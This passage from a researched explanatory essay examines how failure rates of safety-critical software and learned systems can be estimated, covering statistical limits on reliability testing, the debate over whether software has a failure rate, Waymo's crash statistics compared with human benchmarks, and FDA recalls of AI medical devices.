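Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target takes 16 days of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a British defence laboratory's automated tests of a control algorithm already in service, which ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core would need about four hours for the 4.6 million clean tests that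 support a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence. For real-time software, the corresponding requirement is 4.6 million hours of testing. Most of the computing time in Ashmore's tests went on the oracle, a runnable version of the formal specification that was needed to check whether the outputs were right. Without it, each core could run about a million cases a second.

### Other evidence besides testing

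An engineer usually knows more about a system than its test results, and Littlewood and Strigini asked how much that knowledge could help. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Start with an observer who has no preference among possible failure rates. After t hours without a failure, the observer's belief in a failure rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt), the chance of a clean run at that rate. Averaging the chance of surviving s more hours over all these rates gives

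**P(no failure in the next s hours) = t ÷ (t + s)**

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Showing an even chance of a billion hours without failure requires first observing a billion hours without failure.

An engineer with good reason for optimism can start from a more favourable belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the engineer needed to put the chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

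A developer's track record can justify only some of that initial belief. Suppose a firm has used its method on ten projects and produced ultra-reliable software every time. An observer who starts with no view of the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that the eleventh project resembles the first ten and that someone has established that all ten were ultra-reliable.

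Redundancy looks more promising in theory. If three separately written programs run once a second and vote on each output, and each fails on one execution in a million, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, provided the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the probability of system failure could be as high as one in 100 in each hour. Testing can't settle which figure is closer to the truth, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably never record a joint failure.

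Littlewood suggests a better use of a second system, which is to make it so simple that engineers can prove it has no design faults. The Sizewell B nuclear plant has a software protection system of 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired backup, for which such a proof may be possible. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that the proof is wrong, and testing shows that the software fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Even if a flawed backup always failed when the software did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. This calculation assumes that the software's failures are independent of whether the backup has a flaw, which is much easier to believe than that two programs will fail on different inputs.

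Software can still be very reliable. The Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood argues that knowing a system is this reliable after years of service is very different from claiming it beforehand.

### Miles of driving

Driverless cars raise the same difficulty in a less extreme form. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The required distance depends on which of these rates one compares and what exactly one wants to show.

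| What the driving must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

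The 275 million miles comes from the same zero-failure bound, 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The last row requires the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, which for deaths would take the same fleet about 500 years. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's 55 test cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously and had 11 crashes.

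The mileages in the second and third rows are so high because both depend on counting failures. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. Small improvements are also hard to distinguish from chance. A car only 5% safer than human drivers would have to cover 215 billion miles to show that it is safer.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula, and the approximation makes little difference where dozens of deaths are expected. It matters a good deal for much safer cars. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a required distance of 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a run with no deaths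 needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. A large commercial fleet could drive that far, but the billions of miles needed to detect a 20% improvement would take much longer.

### Does software have a failure rate at all?

All of these calculations assume that a system has a fixed probability of failing. Some engineers don't accept this for software because, unlike metal that fatigues or circuits that corrode, a conventional program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. Daniels and Tudor think its reliability can only be 1 or 0. Standards bodies are also divided. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while DO-178C, the airliner software standard, warns engineers not to treat its software levels as failure rates.

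In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 thread on a system-safety mailing list, Tudor denied that running a program is a random process. Ladkin and Littlewood place the randomness in the arrival of inputs. They accept that a program which fails on an input will always fail on it, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. The probability of failure on demand can therefore come entirely from the frequencies of the inputs. Butler and Finelli agree, but they doubt that anyone can measure the probability when it is very small.

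Daniels and Tudor's better objection is that the probability of failure doesn't stay constant. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run. By the 3/n rule, the 65,535 successful runs before it would suggest a failure probability below one in 20,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Another program can't handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

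Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example meets the conditions for using the statistics. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same chance of success each time, such as repeated tosses of one coin. An assessor first has to define a trial, including the state in which it starts. If the program resets its memory before each trial, the counter never overflows; otherwise, the trials aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply. In the leap-year example, the date is an input to the program, and a test that never included 29 February can't support a claim about that date.

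This is correct, but demanding for the assessor. Tomorrow's date is always new, so an assessor who can't explain which features of a date matter has no basis for a claim about tomorrow. To explain that, the assessor has to look inside the program, and the statistical method was appealing because a clean operating record might make this unnecessary.

Ladkin and Littlewood acknowledge that the conditions are strict: someone must detect every failure, future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, and the program must carry nothing over from one trial to the next. Some programs with memory still qualify. A controller that stores recent temperatures to see how fast they are rising can count as memoryless if the assessor treats the whole series of readings as one input. Hidden outside influences are harder to deal with. In one assessment, the developer assured the assessors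 that the software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after they switched on a GPS jammer.

They also describe a typical client, who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than their table requires for SIL 3. But an operating system's behavior depends on what has happened since it started, so a trial has to run from start-up to shutdown, and everything the system receives in between counts as a single input. Such a long sequence will almost never occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how the client could show that future use will match the logs, so the 100 million hours don't support a claim of SIL 3.

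Daniels and Tudor raise two further objections that apply to almost any attempt to gather evidence quickly. First, running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Testing a thousand copies of the Palmdale air traffic control system for a day each, for example, would have logged 24,000 hours without failure, because the timer that shut the system down would not have finished its countdown in any of them. Second, evidence about one version doesn't carry over to the next without an argument that the changes are harmless. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions imply much the same, so a developer who updates a product every month may never collect enough evidence about any one version.

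The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Daniels and Tudor allow that the statistics may suit a simple interlock with no memory. Littlewood, in a message to the same mailing list, says his paper with Ladkin contains "no advocacy" and offers models that are plausible for many systems. Ladkin's 2016 slides list reactor shutdown at 999 successes in 1,000 as a case where the method works, and airliner flight control as one where it doesn't. Both sides reject looking up a number in Annex D and declaring the software safe.

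They still differ on what to use instead. Daniels and Tudor prefer mathematical proof and the development process set out in DO-178C, and they cite nearly 30 years of airline service as evidence that the process works. But they are then inferring future safety from a count of failures over a period of use, across many programs, versions and environments. That is also a statistical argument, so it is open to the same objections they raise against others.

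### Why airliners do better than their tests can show

*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) shows that airliners are far safer than testing alone could demonstrate. Realistic testing can demonstrate a rate of about one failure in 10,000 hours. Suppose each airliner has 100 critical systems that only just meet this limit, every failure is catastrophic, and the world's fleet flies 50 million hours a year. There would then be 10⁻⁴ × 100 × 5 × 10⁷, or 500,000, fatal accidents a year. The record showed about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes, including pilot error.

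The 500,000 figure assumes the highest failure rate that the tests did not rule out, so it is not a forecast. The 40 accidents also give an upper bound on the failure rate. Even if critical systems had caused all of them, that would be one accident per 125 million system-hours. But this evidence became available only after the aircraft had flown.

Bishop wanted an argument that a regulator could use earlier. His idea was that a software fault doesn't go on causing failures forever, because engineers eventually find it and remove it from the whole fleet. Suppose that after each failure they have a probability p_fix of diagnosing the fault and repairing it correctly. The fault certainly causes its first failure, if it causes any. It causes a second with probability 1 − p_fix, a third with probability (1 − p_fix)², and so on. The expected total is

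**1 + (1 − p_fix) + (1 − p_fix)² + … = 1 ÷ p_fix**

With N dangerous faults, the expected number of failures is at most N ÷ p_fix. Pilots and backup systems prevent most failures from becoming accidents. If p_acc is the chance that they don't, then

**expected accidents over the fleet's lifetime ≤ N × p_acc ÷ p_fix**

This bound doesn't depend on the failure rate. A rarer fault takes longer to cause failures, but it doesn't cause more of them before someone fixes it. The bound doesn't depend on fleet size either, provided the fleet stays grounded while engineers work on each fix.

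In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, and one failure in ten leads engineers to fix the fault. The fix rate is low because failures happen in the air and investigators have to reconstruct them from recorded data. On average, the fault would cause 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 failures before it was fixed, and 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 accidents. The fleet would therefore have about a 99% chance of never having an accident caused by this software.

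Airlines rarely ground a fleet for every software failure, so Bishop also allowed for delays in fixing the fault. He assumed that the manufacturer sells ten units a month, that each is in use 60% of the time, and that the software fails once in 10,000 hours. If each attempted fix takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Over five years of sales, the units would run for about 7.9 million hours in total. Without any fixes, the expected number of accidents over that time would be 0.79, so fixing the fault prevents about 97% of them.

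Bishop gives the total as 16 million hours and uses it to calculate a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. His own formula yields half that total, which raises the rate to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. He also says that a one-month delay would bring the rate below the airliner target of 10⁻⁹, but with the corrected total the rate would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

The bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. Bishop considers his values realistic but calls for more research on how to estimate them. He also assumes that fixes add no new faults, except ones close enough to the old fault to count as a failed repair. That is a strong assumption, because Adams found that most failures came from faulty fixes. A neural network may also have no separate fault to remove.

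Regulators and safety standards did not accept this type of argument when Bishop wrote. One reason for caution is that the first passengers could face a much higher risk than the low average over the fleet's lifetime. Bishop suggests using the bound to support a claim that the critical code contains no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, the software in his example would still have a 98% chance of never causing an accident.

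## How often do driverless cars fail on the road?

Driverless taxis come closer than any other learned system to having a trustworthy failure rate. American operators must report their crashes to the federal government, and police records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets. The largest operator, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also publishes its mileage. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

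Crash statistics include some crashes that the software didn't cause and omit failures that don't lead to a crash. For example, if someone runs into a Waymo that is waiting at a red light, Waymo's statistics include the crash. If a Waymo illegally drives past a stopped school bus, they don't include the incident unless the car hits something.

### The learned parts of the car

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned components. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to pick out the objects around the car. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this component can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane is physically clear. The third uses the results from both to predict what other road users will do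 and propose a path. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them.

A separate layer then checks each proposed path and blocks any that risks a collision or breaks a limit. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based too, although the physical constraints and traffic laws it applies are fixed. The car also has detailed maps and can signal a remote employee for help in a confusing situation. Some competitors rely more on a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president argues that this adds risk because even the best models still hallucinate.

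Waymo's crash rate therefore measures the whole system, including the checks, the maps and the remote staff, and nobody outside the company can tell how often the learned driver would crash without them. The rate also averages over many software versions. Daniels and Tudor would object, because evidence about one version of a program doesn't automatically apply to the next. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent versions account for most of the miles.

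### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

The crash counts come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first the order covered almost any contact. Both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

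In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report crashes without injuries unless they cause more than $1,000 of damage, involve a single vehicle, or involve the automated car striking something. No human crash record uses such a rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers. Companies must still report crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and Waymo expects its comparisons for those crashes to be unaffected.

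The next table gives the results through June 2026. Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts are calculated from these.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
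| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Two of the three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Three is a small number, so we need to ask how far chance could have affected it. Rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution. If Waymo's true crash rate would produce m serious crashes over this distance on average, the chance of seeing three or fewer is

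**P(3 or fewer) = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)**

The chance of seeing three or fewer serious crashes falls to 2.5% when m is 8.77, the upper end of the 95% interval. The lower end is 0.62, where the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5%. Dividing the three crashes and both ends of the interval by 271.3 million miles gives a rate of 1.1 serious crashes per 100 million miles, with an interval from 0.23 to 3.2. The human rate is about 21, so the true reduction could be anywhere between 85% and 99%, allowing only for chance.

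The previous release, Waymo (2026), covered just over 220 million miles through March and gave a 94% reduction in serious crashes, up from 85% at 56.7 million miles. There were so few serious crashes that the increase could easily be luck rather than a sign that the cars are improving.

The interval also doesn't account for misclassified crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report describes a death or an incapacitating injury, and it records the severity as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo's rate would double and the reduction would fall to 90%.

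### Building the human benchmark

The comparison is reliable only if the estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same trips is accurate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. It estimates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in state police records by official estimates of the miles people drive. The researchers matched the vehicle types, road types and places to Waymo's driving, which meant leaving out freeways. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

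A fair comparison between Waymo and the national crash data has to count vehicles, not crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo knows the mileage of only its own car in each crash, so its rate should be compared with the vehicle rate. Using the crash rate would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

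Location affects the human benchmark even more. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human figures by how much its cars drive in each area. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages.

Finally, NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and Waymo raises its any-injury benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes.

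### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or happened under manual driving, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736. They then read the company's description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

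Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymos with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval: 60% to 75% fewer). Most of the human miles come from different cities than most of Waymo's, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove barely changes the reduction, to about 67%.

The researchers consider their method conservative because the regulator's files mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But the files also mention it in 16% of the 577 crashes the researchers judged not reportable. Across all groups, about 180 crashes had police involvement mentioned in the files, more than the 159 in the researchers' count. If the same were true of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would be about 64%.

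The two studies differ most on San Francisco. Waymo's page shows 90% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers look better in a count of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues' rates for injury crashes alone imply a 76% reduction.

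Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the areas covered, because the IIHS figure is for the whole urban region and Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's weighting seems more realistic for a taxi service, but the benchmark depends heavily on this modelling decision. In Phoenix, by contrast, the IIHS data show a larger reduction in injury crashes than Waymo's, 81% compared with 71%.

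In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that result is weak because it is based on two crashes. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that result is equally weak because it is based on three crashes and has an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

### What the miles show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving any company's automated cars between July 2021 and the end of 2024. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's first 50 million miles would have included an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, with about a one-in-three chance of none. The absence of fatal crashes through 2024 was therefore very weak evidence that automated cars were safer than human drivers.

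At the human rate, drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but any would be among its three serious crashes. If none of the three was fatal, the true rate is probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the interval is 0.23 to 3.2, as calculated above, which includes the human rate. A driver with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes over this distance about 15% of the time.

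Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles. That would take Waymo more than 50 years at its pace between April and June 2026, when it drove roughly 50 million miles. If its cars are 80% safer, it would need a total of 580 million miles, which it would reach in less than two years at the same pace.

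Waymo used its own simulator to reconstruct past fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own simulator and can cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, while driverless cars might have others.

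### Empty cars and careful comparisons

The journalist Andrew Hawkins reported in 2026 that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, for example, objects that driverless taxis often have nobody in them. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, so an equally bad crash is less likely to injure anyone if one of the cars is an empty Waymo.

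Driverless car crashes injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and 81% of their crashes only damaged property, compared with 55% when someone was inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied the more severe driverless crashes reported by all operators between 2021 and 2024. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had people inside, the share was 44%. Jang attributes about 42% of the difference in severity to empty cars.

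Empty Waymos account for much less of the difference in injury rates. If the empty Waymos in the IIHS study had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 39% more injury crashes, and the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo also points out that its figures include injuries to people inside and outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

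Empty miles matter when measuring injuries per mile of passenger travel. If Waymo's cars drive half their miles without a passenger, that rate is twice the rate per mile driven. Teoh and colleagues note that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public.

Another objection is that the human average is too easy to beat, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that these people are on the road and that its taxis replace some of their driving. That justifies the comparison as a measure of public benefit, but as Teoh and colleagues write, having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless car safe. Waymo has no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them.

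A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the complaint that Waymo's cars are newer than most. It examined insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's taxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are cautious because Waymo's taxis drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. These cities also get almost no snow. Whatever the benchmark, Waymo's results are good evidence about driving in these conditions but provide little evidence about driving on snowy mountain roads.

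### How many crashes were the software's fault?

Most of Waymo's crashes don't look like driving errors. Nearly half of its injury crashes, 88 of 183, were front-to-rear collisions. Among the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was the rear vehicle in two front-to-rear crashes and the front vehicle in 13. Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, which suggests that they don't cause these crashes by braking abruptly, though the margin of error just includes no difference.

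Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. That is one crash per 5 to 10 million miles, which is probably the closest thing to a failure rate for Waymo's driving software. The overall crash rate is much higher, at one per 780,000 miles.

The judgement depends on descriptions written by the operators. Jang tested this by asking a language model to decide from them which vehicle had struck the other. Records of where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these, despite instructions to judge by the contact alone. The human readers at IIHS may have been harder to sway, but they worked from similar texts.

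Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes over several months and found that most were due to human error. In the crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault, the front left wheel came off a taxi in Austin and the passenger suffered a minor injury. That was a failure of the car unrelated to its learned software.

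### School buses and other failures without a crash

American drivers must stop when a school bus stops and flashes its red lights. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because its software could let them drive past a stopped bus. For a driverless taxi, a recall usually means a software update. By then, Austin's school district had recorded at least 19 such cases since the start of the school year. No child was hurt, so injury rates don't include these cases.

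Several of the Austin cases happened after Waymo had sent out an update meant to fix the problem. That repair failed, and Bishop's bound on airliner accidents depends on how often repairs succeed.

The rate for this failure should also be calculated per encounter with a stopped school bus, rather than per mile. This is called the probability of failure on demand. Nineteen failures would be alarming in 1,000 encounters and much less so in 100,000, but Waymo hasn't published the number of encounters. Dividing the failures by all the miles its cars drove in Austin would give a tiny rate, because most of those miles involved no school bus.

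In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because its taxis had been hitting chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed. These crashes injured nobody, so the figures that Waymo now highlights would not include them either. Crash data also don't include the trouble that a driverless car can cause by stopping in the road, unless something hits it.

Recalls and investigations can reveal a specific weakness that a low average crash rate hides. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash barely changes a rate based on 271 million miles, but the investigation may show whether the car should have slowed down earlier.

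### Operators that don't publish their mileage

Waymo's good results can't be extended to driverless cars in general. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a competing service in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two companies' crash rates over their early driverless miles there, counting even minor contacts. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles and Cruise had about 60. Cruise's rate was also well above the human benchmark. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and General Motors later closed the service.

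Even this comparison is impossible for most other American operators. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes but not their miles. The institute counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in the same period, but without the mileage, nobody outside Zoox can tell whether that is good or bad.

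Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car, and has released only limited mileage figures. Even with full figures, a crash rate for the miles driven with an employee aboard would not be comparable with Waymo's, because an employee who can stop the car will prevent some crashes. Tesla also accounts for most of the federal crash reports on driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver's constant attention. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile.

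The Chinese company Baidu, whose Apollo Go is among the largest robotaxi services in the world, announces how many rides its cars have given and how far they have driven. But there is no public file of Chinese crash reports comparable to NHTSA's, so independent researchers can't check how many crashes Baidu's cars, or those of other Chinese operators, have had over the distance they've driven.

Even the American files can be misread. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of its driverless cars, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that a search for "none" between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, so a study meant to cover all driverless cars could end up covering almost only Waymo. Tows are also a poor sign of a severe crash, because operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, for example after a knock to a sensor. In 791 crashes only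 the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

### Why disengagement reports fell out of use

Before driverless cars had driven many miles, journalists and investors often ranked companies by their disengagements, the times when the automation switched off or the test driver took over. California required companies testing automated cars to report these each year. Dividing the miles driven by the disengagements gave a figure that looked like a failure rate.

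The disengagement rate mostly measured how companies tested their cars. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, even if the software was the same. Companies also chose their own routes, so one that tested on difficult streets would look worse than one that stayed on quiet suburban roads, and they differed over which takeovers had to be reported. A company could improve its ranking by testing less ambitiously, which regulators should not want to encourage.

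Waymo simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained drivers on board and counts simulated collisions along with real ones. The software ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in simulation, after that vehicle had cut in and immediately braked. Counting real and simulated collisions is a much better measure than counting takeovers, but it depends on guessing how the other driver would have reacted. Once a company removes the test driver, there are no takeovers to count.

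## How often do medical, policing and other single-purpose models fail after release?

Waymo's crash rate is known because the company counts its miles and has to report its crashes. For models that do a single job, such as reading a scan, predicting an infection or matching a face, there are rarely records of both use and failures. The FDA publishes recalls of medical devices but has no count of how often doctors use them. London's police count the faces their cameras scan, but they don't know how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert.

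### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, most of which analyse medical images. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the 903 devices on the list up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

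Two other teams found slightly higher shares using different versions of the list and different ways of matching recalls to devices. Their papers are *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

| Count | Devices | Recalled devices | Separate recalls | Leading causes or problems |
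|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | not given | use the manufacturer didn't intend, software operation, wrong output |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 | diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls), delay or loss of function (44) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 | software issues (85 recalls) |

All three shares understate the risk over a device's lifetime, because many devices were new when the counts ended. The list has since grown to 1,247 devices (Healthcare Brew, 2025). Lee and colleagues allowed for the devices' different ages by following each one only for as long as it had been on the market. They estimate that 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The yearly risk falls from 3.4% in the first year to about 0.9% in the fourth and fifth. It may fall because users find the most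 frequent faults first, as they did with IBM's products, or because manufacturers watch new devices more closely.

Many of these recalls have little to do with a learned model. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* gives examples that include low battery life, a faulty locking mechanism that stopped a scanner from working, and badly made chemical probes that produced false positives. Its software examples include lost scans and scans sent to several patients, which ordinary code could cause just as easily. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. The software-only group is the better guide to the models themselves, but it includes only 14 recalled devices.

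Clinical testing before release seems to reduce recalls. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a published clinical performance study, compared with 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with no information about this in their documents. After adjusting for other differences, however, Ren and colleagues estimated that the last group's recall risk was 1.39 times that of tested devices (interval: 0.84 to 3.52), so it may be no higher. Lee and colleagues found a clearer link, with odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (interval: 1.6 to 4.7).

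As with conventional devices, the share recalled does not measure failures per use. Suppose two devices each misread 50 scans a year, one out of 1,000 scans and the other out of a million. The first fails a thousand times as often per scan, but if both are recalled, each counts as one recalled device.

A recall also usually means that a device did something its manufacturer didn't intend. If a manufacturer says its model finds 90% of tumours, and it does, the model will miss one tumour in ten for as long as hospitals use it, but those misses won't be a reason for a recall. A developer may also correct a model through an ordinary software update, which Lee and colleagues could not count unless the manufacturer had labelled it a recall.

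### Reports of individual incidents

Adverse event reports describe single incidents, so they should come closer to a count of failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023. If those were all the failures, the devices would be very reliable, averaging little more than one failure each in 14 years.

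Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory instrument that identifies bacteria, and most of its reports concern misidentified microbes. The other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this can't be right, because the four most-reported product types in their table account for only 82%. They also warn that the manufacturers of the top two products may simply report more diligently.

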